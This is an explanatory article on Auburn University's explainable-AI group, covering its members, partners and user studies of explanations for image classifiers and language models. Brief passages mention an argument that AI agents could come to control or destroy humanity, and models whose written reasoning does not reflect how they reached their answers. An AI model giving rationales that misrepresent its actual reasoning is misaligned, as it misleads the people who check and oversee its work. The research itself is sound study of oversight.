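# Anh Nguyen's research group at Auburn University: its people, partners and ideas

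## Who is in the group and who works with it

Anh (Totti) Nguyen is an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and Software Engineering (CSSE) at Auburn University in Alabama. His research group studies neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training on examples. Because programmers don't write the rules a network follows, they can't simply read those rules to see why it gave a particular answer. The group works on ways to explain these answers to people and looks for simple inputs on which well-regarded networks fail. Across its papers, the group argues that explanations must be judged by whether they help people, that a model should explain before it answers, and that high test scores can hide a model's failure to use its input.

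Auburn University lists Nguyen's degrees as a bachelor's from Assumption University and a master's and doctorate from the University of Wyoming, all in computer science. At Wyoming, Nguyen worked on fooling images, which mean nothing to a person but which a network confidently labels. For a 2015 paper, Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made many of these images by artificial evolution. They started with random patterns, kept those to which the network gave the highest score for some label, altered them at random, and repeated the process. The surviving patterns looked like static or wallpaper, but the network labelled them as familiar animals and objects with more than 99 percent confidence.

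Nguyen's other early subject, feature visualization, uses a similar search but aims to produce a picture of what a single unit inside the network responds to. A researcher starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the unit respond more strongly. Without constraints, this search also tends to end in static, so Nguyen and colleagues limited it to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, could produce.

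### Some basic terms

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. Its answer is the label with the highest score. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after the classifier has given its answer. For images, the explanation is usually an attribution map, a heatmap that marks the parts of the picture that supposedly led to the answer.

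LIME, a widely used attribution method, is a good example of how such a map comes about. The method divides the input into n parts, makes many copies with different parts missing, and records the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to those scores:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps part i and 0 if the part is missing. The weights w₁ to wₙ make up the map, and a large positive weight means that the score tended to fall when that part was missing. A photograph or sentence with parts missing resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's scores on the copies may be a poor guide to how it handles an ordinary input. Thang Pham, a doctoral student of Nguyen's, tried to fix this for text by filling the gaps with words from BERT, a language model made by Google. Pham (2024) reports in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy of Artificial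 Intelligence* that this was of little use except with methods such as LIME, which produce unnatural samples.

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs differ from its training data. The difference may be natural, such as a school bus photographed from an odd angle, or adversarial, meaning that someone has slightly altered the pixels to cause a mistake.

A vision language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Taesiri (2024), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Video Game Quality Assurance*, describes a common design in which an image encoder turns the picture into a set of features, and a further step projects those features into the internal space of a language model, which can then converse about the picture. Engineers call this late fusion because it joins two separately trained models. In early fusion, they train one system on text and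 images together. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, argue that either kind may inherit strong expectations from its training text, for instance that chickens have two legs.

### Doctorates under Nguyen

Pham arrived at Auburn in August 2019 after six years in industry and finished in August 2024. The first part of the dissertation is about classifiers built on BERT, which often ignored word order on a standard set of language tests. The last part presents PEEB, a bird classifier that matches written descriptions of a bird's parts to regions of a photograph. In October 2024 Pham was still at Adobe, on a third internship, building language models small enough to run on a phone. After graduating, Pham was looking for a full-time job in machine learning.

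Peijie Chen, a doctoral student from 2018 to 2024, had a background in telecommunications and electrical engineering. Chen studied whether networks trained to withstand adversarial images were also easier to explain, comparing nine attribution methods across twelve networks. Chen also worked on gScoreCAM, an attribution method for CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a caption match. Many of CLIP's internal channels are noisy, so gScoreCAM uses only the 10% to which the score is most sensitive. Chen is now a senior machine learning engineer at Noteworthy AI, after an earlier internship there on object and defect detection.

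Several people in the group's author lists share the surname Nguyen, the most common Vietnamese surname. Giang Nguyen earned a master's degree at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, before coming to Auburn on a Presidential Research Fellowship. Giang Nguyen's *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes* (2025) argues for models that give a traceable rationale before every answer. After graduating in August 2025, Giang Nguyen became a research scientist at Guide Labs, a San Francisco company that builds interpretable AI.

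### Later members

Tin Nguyen joined as a doctoral student in August 2022, with a master's from Sejong University in Seoul. Tin Nguyen (2025) was still a doctoral candidate at the end of December 2025, with a proposal on grounding in multimodal models, meaning tying what a model writes to particular parts of its input. Tin Nguyen shares first authorship of PEEB with Pham and Chen, and co-led work with Logan Bolton on Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompting method in which a language model tags the facts in a question that its answer relies on.

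Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi is the lead author of the group's work on simple visual tasks that VLMs get wrong. A new journal, *Nature Communications AI & Computing*, has accepted an extended version of that work, according to *Doctoral student in CSSE is lead author on research paper* (Wingard, 2026). In September 2026, Rahmanzadehgervi was still a doctoral student at Auburn and was interning at Google DeepMind in San Francisco, working on a related problem in which a model's image encoder captures visual detail that never reaches the part of the model that processes language.

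Bolton, who appears on many of these papers, was an undergraduate. He joined the laboratory in June 2024, received a bachelor's degree in May 2026 and moved to New York University for a master's that September. The Computing Research Association gave him an honorable mention in its 2024–25 awards for undergraduate researchers. He told McAdory (2025), in *Three students in CSSE earn Computing Research Association Outstanding Researcher Awards*, that he had expected "brute force intern type work" but found that Nguyen and the doctoral students wanted his opinions.

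Brandon Collins and Hung Huy Nguyen, two newer Auburn researchers, share first authorship with Bolton on *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026), a system that prompts a VLM to draw its explanation on top of the user's image. The paper lists who did what, which gives some idea of how the group divides a project. Collins led the work on the method and its code. Bolton built the maze and falling-ball tests and ran the open-source models. Hung Huy Nguyen assembled the tests of counting, outlining and part labelling from existing datasets, and led a study of how far human and machine judges agreed. Anh Nguyen supervised, and Rahmanzadehgervi gave feedback.

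### Students who belonged elsewhere

Author lists make the group look larger than it is, because several of its regular co-authors studied at other universities.

An Vo led *Vision Language Models are Biased*, which tests whether VLMs count what a picture shows or rely on what is usually true of its subject. In mid-2025 Vo was a second-year master's student at KAIST, working with Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen. Of the paper's six authors, Vo, Vy Tuong Dang and Kim gave KAIST as their affiliation, Khai-Nguyen Nguyen was at the College of William and Mary, Mohammad Reza Taesiri was at the University of Alberta, and only Anh Nguyen was at Auburn. The paper lists Kim and Anh Nguyen as equal advisers, so it is fairer to call it joint work by two laboratories than an Auburn paper.

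KAIST also brought funding. Vo and colleagues acknowledge grants from the National Research Foundation of Korea and from a Korean government programme that trains technical staff for the regions. A Hyundai Motor scholarship for students from Southeast Asia paid for Vo's degree. At Auburn, Nguyen supervised the work, and Rahmanzadehgervi and Bolton commented on early results. The partnership also produced B-score, a method for looking for bias in a language model by comparing its answers across repeated questions. Vo presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

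Taesiri has worked with Nguyen for longer and on more papers, but took a doctorate in Alberta's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. The home laboratory there was ASGAARD, which studies software and games under Cor-Paul Bezemer, whom the University of Alberta lists as an associate professor. Taesiri's thesis is about finding bugs in video games, and part of the work was a collaboration with the game publisher Ubisoft. It contains three studies:

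- a search engine that finds gameplay videos from a written description of a bug, such as a horse in the air;
- GlitchBench, a set of images of game glitches for testing VLMs;
- VideoGameBunny, a model that Taesiri trained on 389,565 pairs of game images and instructions.

Taesiri names Bezemer as supervising author on all three and Nguyen only on GlitchBench. This suggests that the Alberta side contributed its experience in software testing, which involves looking for unusual cases that break a program, and its work with games, which contain many such cases. A glitch such as a character with a missing head or a car hanging in mid-air can be used to test whether a VLM detects what an image shows. One member of the Alberta project made more examples to order in the Unity game engine.

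Taesiri kept publishing with the Auburn group after the thesis. The 2025 paper with Vo still lists Taesiri's affiliation as Alberta, but in 2026 Collins and colleagues listed Taesiri as an independent researcher. That September, Wingard called Taesiri a "machine learning scientist" without naming an employer.

Chirag Agarwal's connection is older. Agarwal and Nguyen began collaborating with a 2018 preprint on making classifiers more robust, and they published four papers together in 2019 and 2020. Agarwal spent only the summer of 2019 at Auburn, as a research assistant, and completed a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois at Chicago in 2020 (Agarwal, 2025). Nguyen was one of the five members of the thesis committee.

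Two of the joint papers deal with the reliability of attribution maps. One, with Naman Bansal, measured how much a map changes when the user changes the settings of the method that produces it. The other addressed the problem that Pham met in text, but for images. It used a generative model to fill the region that an attribution method removes, so that the classifier receives a plausible picture instead of one with a grey patch. Agarwal was later a postdoc at Harvard, moved to Adobe's lab in India, returned to Harvard for a second postdoc period, and has been an assistant professor at the University of Virginia since 2024. There Agarwal leads the Aikyam lab, which the university describes as working on trustworthy machine learning. Agarwal has continued to work with the Auburn group, and in 2025 co-wrote a study with Giang Nguyen, Anh Nguyen and others on whether interactive explanations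 help people check a language model's reasoning.

### Adobe and the grants

The group's main industrial partner is Adobe Research. Trung Bui, who according to Adobe Research manages its Natural Language Group, co-authored all four conference papers from Pham's doctorate. Seunghyun Yoon, a research scientist there, co-authored two of them.

Pham's internships show how closely the group and Adobe worked. During the first, in 2021, Pham led about fifteen people in building a dataset on the meaning of phrases in context. In 2023 Pham, Yoon, Bui and Nguyen published Phrase-in-Context, a test on the same subject. Pham notes that a phrase-search system from the 2021 internship might be added to Acrobat. In the second internship, Pham collected image-editing requests from Reddit. Bolton, Collins and Taesiri later worked with Adobe researchers on a related question, how much of what people ask of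 Photoshop an AI editor could already do. Adobe staff co-wrote that study and the company also gave money, so the study is best treated as joint work with a party that has a commercial interest in the answer.

Adobe donated money to Auburn and also helped to pay for Pham's assistantship. The NaphCare Foundation has donated as well. Public funding for Nguyen's work comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency. Vo and colleagues acknowledge two of its grants, numbers 1850117 and 2145767, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge the second. An NSF CAREER award, a type of grant for junior faculty, also supported a free club at Auburn that teaches coding, robotics and AI to primary-school children. Tin Nguyen taught there in autumn 2022.

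## The view that explanations must be judged by whether they help people

People usually consult an explanation to help them decide something, such as whether to trust a classifier's answer. The group holds that an explanation is only as good as the decisions it leads to. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bee eater" and an attribution map highlights the bird. The map looks right, but it could look the same if the bird were a lorikeet. An automatic score for how well the map overlaps the bird could also be the same in both cases. To learn whether the map helps people catch such mistakes, researchers have to show it to some people, withhold it from others and compare their decisions. In the slides *About my research*, Giang Nguyen objects that researchers had tested dozens of attribution methods on automatic benchmarks "rather than humans".

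### Doubts about the maps

The group had already found problems with the maps themselves. Anyone who runs an attribution method has to choose its settings, often by guesswork. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) changed these settings one at a time for several well-known methods. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. LIME picks at random which parts of a picture to hide, and rerunning it with a different random seed often gave a different map.

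Another method slides a grey square across the picture and records how far the classifier's score falls at each position. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball against an empty background. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and eventually became larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because hiding a small piece of the ball hardly changed the score. A good size for the square therefore depends on the size of the object, which the method cannot measure.

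Researchers usually report a method's average accuracy over a whole dataset, but these averages hid much of the variation. A doctor who has one scan and one map cannot tell from an average how accurate that map is.

A cleaner map can also be misleading. SmoothGrad produces one by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of a picture. But as Bansal and colleagues added copies, the maps for an ordinary network looked more and more like those for a different network trained to withstand adversarial images. Maps for such robust networks were more stable, but the networks were worse classifiers. The robust ResNet-50 scored 56.25% on ImageNet, compared with 75.59% for the ordinary one. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) extends the same question to methods that trace a model's output back to its training examples.

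### Filling in what the method removes

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, attribute part of the problem to the grey patches. In one example, a classifier recognised a freight car in a photograph with a probability of 0.832. Hiding part of the car lowered this to 0.391, while greying out the background and leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003. The classifier probably gave that last score because it had not been trained on pictures like that, not because the background mattered more than the car. In a test on 200 images, it labelled about a fifth of LIME's greyed copies as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a kind of mushroom.

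They filled the gaps with a generative model called an inpainter. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) had already tried this in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. Agarwal and Nguyen argue that the earlier method used the inpainter to generate a background around an object, although it was trained to do the reverse. They used it to remove the object instead. LIME's error in locating objects fell from 28.05% to 26.55%, and its maps changed less from one random seed to the next. These are modest gains on automatic measures, and the experiments involved no users.

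For text, the same idea did less. The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and see how far the classifier's confidence f falls:

attribution of word i = f(text) − f(text without word i)

To avoid the unnatural sentences that this produces, Input Marginalization, which Kim and colleagues published in 2020, has BERT suggest replacements and averages over them. Apart from a change of scale, the formula becomes:

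attribution of word i = f(text) − Σ p(w) · f(text with w in place of word i)

Here p(w) is the probability that BERT gives to the word w. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a flaw in this method. When the first word of "hot air balloons" is hidden, BERT gives "hot" a probability close to 1. The replacement is then nearly always the original word, so the two terms cancel out and "hot" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed close to zero even when Pham and colleagues scrambled the classifier's final layer.

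Pham and colleagues also found that Input Marginalization had looked good because Kim and colleagues had scored it with a test that, like the method itself, used BERT to replace words. It came first on that test but last, behind plain deletion, on a version that deleted words, so each test favoured the method that worked the same way. On four other measures, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that Input Marginalization was better than deletion.

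Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about one to five points. LIME deletes about half the words, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. In that case, BERT's replacements did bring a small, consistent improvement on tests that retrained the classifier, but the resulting maps were no closer to the words that people had marked as important.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods of making minimal changes to a text so that a classifier gives it a different label. Large language models wrote the most natural versions, but these often left the label unchanged.

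### The 2021 user study

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, put the maps in front of people. Giang Nguyen did the work while at KAIST. Each participant saw a photograph, the label chosen by a classifier called ResNet-34, and the classifier's confidence in it. The task was to accept or reject the label. Participants worked under one of five conditions:

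- the confidence score alone;
- a map from GradCAM, which uses the network's internal signals;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that best supports the label;
- a salient-object map, which marks whatever stands out in the picture and takes no account of the classifier;
- a nearest-neighbour explanation, here the three most similar training images with the predicted label.

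The 320 lay participants came from an online recruitment site, with at least 30 in each condition. About half judged ImageNet pictures, and the rest judged pictures of dogs from 120 breeds. Each person was scored on 30 images and saw ten more that checked whether they were paying attention. The classifier had labelled a third of the test images correctly and a third wrongly, and the remaining third were adversarial images that it also got wrong.

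| What the user saw | Correct decisions, ImageNet (%) | Correct decisions, dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people who saw nearest neighbours did significantly better than people who saw GradCAM or the salient-object map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so the salient-object map, which ignored the classifier, was about as useful as the two meant to explain it. On dogs, people who saw nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected them all would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

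Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet result arose because a heatmap tends to highlight the main object whether or not the label is right, while example pictures give the user something to compare. Pictures of real lorikeets, for instance, show a blue and orange pattern that a bee eater lacks. A lay person has much less to compare when the pictures show two similar breeds of dog.

The result is less damning for heatmaps than the summary in Giang Nguyen's slides, that they "do not help users make better decisions". Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary, non-adversarial pictures in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, accepting its own label whenever its confidence passed a threshold, reached 80.79%. People with only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people who also had a heatmap reached up to 88.77%. But people shown the salient-object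 map also improved, so it's doubtful that the benefit came from learning how the classifier worked.

The study also tested three common automatic scores that measure how well a map picks out the object. Their correlation with human-AI team accuracy was at most 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match, and close to zero for most combinations of map and dataset. This is good evidence against using these scores in place of a user study. However, the study didn't test every automatic score, and the comparison used only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, where most people accepted the label anyway.

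### Matching patches before deciding

Nearest neighbours show what the predicted class looks like, and heatmaps show where to look. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, combined the two in a pair of classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both work in three steps:

1. Find the 50 training images most similar to the input as a whole.
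2. Divide the pictures into a grid of 49 patches and re-rank the 50 images by their five best-matching patches.
3. Take the most common label among the top 20.

The user sees up to five of these images with the matching patches marked. Matching patches helped classify one photograph of an ibex against a cloudy sky. A classifier that compared whole images labeled it "parachute", because parachute pictures also have clouds and blue sky. CHM-Corr matched parts of the animal and labeled it correctly.

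About 60 people tested each method on each dataset. The second dataset was CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Method | Model alone, ImageNet (%) | Model alone, birds (%) | Users, ImageNet (%) | Users, birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 76.13 | 85.83 | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.77 | 85.46 | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr | 74.93 | 84.98 | 78.87 | 67.64 |
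| CHM-Corr | 74.40 | 83.27 | 77.23 | 69.72 |

Users judged equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the model's. The new classifiers were slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures and somewhat more accurate on unusual ones. On images with an adversarial sticker that makes ResNet-50 predict "toaster", CHM-Corr scored 59.86% and ResNet-50 scored 55.04%. Most of that gain came from comparing images with training images in general, since plain nearest neighbours scored 59.30%.

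For birds, the marked patches helped users reject wrong labels. CHM-Corr's users rejected 53.45% of its wrong labels, while ResNet-50's users rejected 41.22% and nearest-neighbour users 33.22%. On ImageNet, people with no explanation did best. That comparison is rough because each classifier makes different mistakes, so each group saw different pictures.

The title of the study refers to "human-AI team accuracy", but there the phrase means a division of labour: the classifier decides when it is confident and people handle the rest. If the classifier keeps a share X of the images, then:

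team accuracy = X × classifier's accuracy on its share + (1 − X) × people's accuracy on the rest

With EMD-Corr on ImageNet, the classifier handled 89.14% of the images itself and was right on 88.37% of those. People were right on 85.19% of the rest, which brought the total to 88.02%, about two points better than the classifier alone. On birds, people were right on only 58.70% of the rest, and the total of 86.86% was no improvement. Across the four classifiers, the average gain was 2.11 points on ImageNet and 0.02 on birds. Nguyen and colleagues report that the best team on both datasets used ResNet-50, which gave no explanations. So the gain came from dividing the work between people and the classifier, and there is no sign that the explanations added to it.

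### An example from each likely class

Nearest neighbours have a built-in bias: they all come from the class that the model has already chosen. If the model confuses two kinds of tern, the user sees several terns that look much like the one in the photograph and accepts the label. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, instead took one example from each of the model's most likely classes. (The Chen here is Valerie Chen of Carnegie Mellon University, not Auburn's Peijie Chen.)

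PCNN also uses these examples to correct the classifier. A second network, the comparator, looks at the input beside the example from each of the ten likeliest classes and estimates how likely it is that the two belong together. PCNN then multiplies the two scores and picks the class with the highest result:

new score for a class = classifier's score × comparator's score

Re-ranking raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59% on birds, from 89.73% to 91.06% on cars and from 85.82% to 86.31% on dogs, but made the system about seven times slower. It also explains only the correction, leaving the first classifier as opaque as before.

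In the user study, 33 people saw five examples from the predicted class and 27 saw one from each of the five most likely classes. Accuracy was 54.55% in the first group, barely better than guessing, and 64.58% in the second. The second group caught more of the wrong labels (49.31%, compared with 22.28%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (79.78%, compared with 90.99%).

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Half the labels in the study were wrong, but in normal use this model errs on only about 11% of bird photographs. If people behaved the same way in normal use, they would be right about 76% of the time with PCNN and 83% with the older explanation. With either one, they would do better to accept every label. PCNN would make people more accurate than the older explanation only if the model were wrong more than about 29% of the time. A user might still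 prefer PCNN if a missed error does far more harm than a needless check. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such explanations could reduce users' confidence too much.

### Letting users steer

The group's own negative result came from a seemingly promising idea, which was to let the user select the patches that a classifier compares. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built a version of CHM-Corr that works this way in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only the bird's body, and corrected itself when the user added the beak.

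Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions on bird photographs. They were right 72.68% of the time with fixed explanations and 73.57% with steerable ones, not a significant difference. They caught about 60% of the classifier's errors with either kind. Steering was most useful when it led the classifier to the right answer, in which case users rejected the original wrong label 65.43% of the time. When the classifier kept giving the wrong label, they rejected it only 52.55% of the time, presumably because its consistency reassured them.

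Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The birds were large and well centred, so the classifier usually focused on the right part of the picture already, and it couldn't classify many pictures correctly whichever part it focused on. The study had too few participants to rule out a small benefit. It still supports the case for testing on people, because an interface that looked useful produced no clear gain in the experiment.

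### Objections to the view

Most participants in these studies were lay people who spent a short session on subjects they knew little about. An ornithologist might make better use of a marked wing patch, and a radiologist might learn over months which maps to ignore. The experts the group tested specialised in machine learning. In 2021, six who used nearest neighbours scored 76.67% and five who used GradCAM scored 68.00%. This matches the lay result, but the samples are very small. The results also may not hold for other kinds of data. In the 2021 paper, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which highlighted words or measurements helped people spot fake reviews and predict low blood oxygen during surgery.

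A user study also can't establish whether an explanation is true. The salient-object map did as well as the real attribution maps even though it contained no information about the classifier. Researchers can test for truth without users by altering the data so that they know what a model must rely on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave written reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model that scored over 97% had to be using the articles. But its attention weights, which many people read as an explanation, gave the articles only 8.6% of the total, when articles made up 7.9% of the words, so they explained the model poorly. The group's view is therefore more convincing as a requirement for explanations meant to guide decisions than as the only test.

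Engineers also use explanations to find faults in a model. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people tend to approve of a map that matches their idea of what matters, but still counts human inspection as useful for debugging. One map that exposes a model's reliance on the background could justify the method, even if the method never helped anyone judge a label. Supporters of the group's view can reply that debugging also involves decisions, and that researchers could measure whether engineers find more faults with the maps than without them. The 2021 paper cites discouraging evidence from Adebayo and colleagues, who found that people debugging models relied mostly on the predicted labels, not on the maps.

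In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly fifty authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further than the Auburn group. They accept that post-hoc tools help with debugging but argue that they have failed as a way to earn users' trust. They propose that experts check a system's predictions against known facts and outcomes instead. ResNet-50's success without explanations in the 2022 teams fits that proposal. But Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review of 34 systems which found that interactive explanations did most to help people understand an AI system. The 2024 Auburn experiment suggests that even if people understand a system better, they may not make better decisions.

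## The view that a model should explain first and answer second

A heatmap explains a label that the classifier has already chosen. In a dissertation, Giang Nguyen argues that models should explain before they answer, for safety reasons. Among threats to humanity such as climate change and nuclear weapons, Giang Nguyen ranks AI agents as perhaps the greatest, because machines more intelligent than people might come to control or destroy humanity. A safe system would follow human values and explain every decision in full. Today's models don't do this, so Giang Nguyen wants to rebuild them to give a traceable rationale before every answer. People could then check a model's values, correct its mistakes and keep some control over it.

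This is Giang Nguyen's own argument. The group's papers on such designs mostly give more everyday reasons, such as helping a user catch an error in a financial table. In either case, a rationale helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer, and if people can tell when the reasoning is bad. Developers would also be slow to adopt a design that made their models much less accurate, but Giang Nguyen claims that explaining first need not have that effect.

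### A classifier that works from descriptions

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, built a bird classifier that computes its label from written descriptions. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, describes 12 parts of each species, such as the throat and wings. This happens once, in advance.
2. Given a photograph, an object detector finds the region that best fits the name of each part.
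3. PEEB converts each region and each description into a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a match score.
4. It adds up the 12 match scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

In symbols, where vᵢ stands for the region showing part i and tᵢ for the species' description of that part:

score of a species = v₁·t₁ + v₂·t₂ + … + v₁₂·t₁₂

The user can see every region, description and match score. The species' name doesn't affect the sum, so a user can change the classifier by editing the descriptions. PEEB's list of 200 species didn't include the eastern bluebird, and PEEB labelled a photograph of one as an indigo bunting, another blue bird. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 descriptions and rewrote those for the throat and wings, using a birdwatching site that describes the bluebird's throat and breast as rusty or brick-red. They added the result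 as a 201st species, and PEEB then chose eastern bluebird. The match score for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74. Nobody had retrained the network or given it a bluebird photograph to learn from. PEEB gave the new label a probability of only 0.0445, though an even spread over 201 species would have given it about 0.005.

After further training on each dataset, PEEB was more accurate than the explainable classifiers Pham and colleagues compared it with. These included ProtoPNet and its successor Deformable ProtoPNet, which compare parts of a picture with examples that were learned in training and that users can't edit. Pham and colleagues count ViT-NeT, in the last row, as a black box.

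| Classifier | Birds, 200 species (%) | Dogs, 120 breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEEB | 88.80 | 92.20 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 86.40 | 86.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 84.04 | 77.30 |
| ViT-NeT | 90.10 | 93.60 |

PEEB's lead depended on extra data. Pham and colleagues first trained it on 294,528 photographs of 10,811 bird species, and on a similar collection for dogs. Without this training, a lower-resolution version scored 77.80% on birds and 74.17% on dogs, below both ProtoPNets. An explainable classifier can come close to the best black boxes, but PEEB needed this extra training to do so.

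### Answering questions about tables

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Giang Nguyen led this work with researchers at J.P. Morgan. In their method, Plan-of-SQLs, a language model writes a plan in plain English. Each step may contain only one condition, such as "select rows where opponents = 0". The model then translates each step into SQL, a standard language for querying databases. Ordinary database software runs the steps in order, each on the previous step's table, and the final step returns the answer. The user sees the plan and the table at each stage, with the relevant cells highlighted.

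In a test of these explanations, 32 computer science students saw a table, a true-or-false statement about it and an explanation, then predicted which answer the model would give. They were right 93.00% of the time with Plan-of-SQLs and between 83.68% and 86.50% of the time with three other methods. The students chose which method to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Predicting a model's answer is easier than judging whether the answer is correct. For the harder task, Giang Nguyen and colleagues used language models as judges in place of people. Plan-of-SQLs came first in most of these comparisons, but the margin depended heavily on the judge. On the true-or-false statements, GPT-4o-mini judged 76.74% of answers correctly with Plan-of-SQLs and 61.36% with the next best method, while for GPT-4o the figures were 72.85% and 70.95%. They defend using language models by noting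 that the judges agreed with people up to 90.59% of the time, but that figure comes from the prediction task. Whether these explanations help people catch wrong answers is still untested.

The method lost little accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 82.70% on the true-or-false statements, about two points behind the best rival, and 59.32% on a harder set of questions, slightly ahead of the others. It needed four calls to the language model per question, while rivals needed 25 to 100. But if the SQL fails to run, a language model answers the question directly, without a plan. This happened for 3.16% of the statements and 13.58% of the harder questions, so the method does not give a traceable rationale for every answer.

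### Highlighted reasoning

When a question doesn't come with a table, a language model usually explains itself in prose. In chain of thought, a common prompting method, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) added highlights to this in a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the places in its reasoning that use them. Software turns the tags into matching colours.

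The tags can stop a model from overlooking part of a question. One problem was to find the largest value of ab²c³d⁴ when the four numbers add up to 10, with the added condition that a = 10 and the others are 0. With ordinary chain of thought, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored the added condition and solved the more familiar problem. With tags, it used the condition and correctly answered 0. Across five language models and 22 tasks, the average gain was between two and three points on most kinds of task, and 11.38 points on puzzles with such an unusual condition.

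The effect on readers was mixed. Tin Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. Each student had up to two minutes per answer and saw either highlighted or plain reasoning.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Correct answers accepted (%) | 84.48 | 78.82 |
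| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 54.83 | 72.21 |

Students accepted about 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without them, so highlights made them worse at catching errors, which is why people check a model's work. Tin Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise users' overall accuracy in practice, because language models are usually right. On these figures, that holds as long as the model is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. But if a model were wrong 10% of the time, highlights would raise users' accuracy only from about 78% to 82%, and someone who accepted every answer would score 90%.

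In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had better results with displays that users could step through. They showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats: plain text, colour-coded text, lines of simple code, or a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities. Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any they thought wrong.

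| Format | Judged correctly (%) | Faulty step found (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats significantly beat plain text on accuracy and on finding the faulty step, but the differences in time weren't significant. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for all three measures, which is probably a copying error, so the separate comparisons between formats are more reliable.

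Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group, so the first column may partly reflect how suspicious each format made people. The results for the faulty step are more convincing, because suspicion doesn't help a student find the right step. The experiment can't show whether the interactive formats avoid the problem with highlights, since each student saw only one correct solution. The interactive formats also added colours, a new layout and a problem summary at once, so it's unclear which of these helped.

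### Does the rationale cause the answer?

A typical language model writes one word at a time and computes each word from all the text so far. Its answer can therefore draw on the reasoning it has just written, but also directly on the question. Putting the reasoning first lets it affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite several studies of this problem from 2023 to 2025. They argue that a model can write a sensible chain of reasoning and still reach its answer for entirely different internal reasons, because nothing in ordinary training connects the two.

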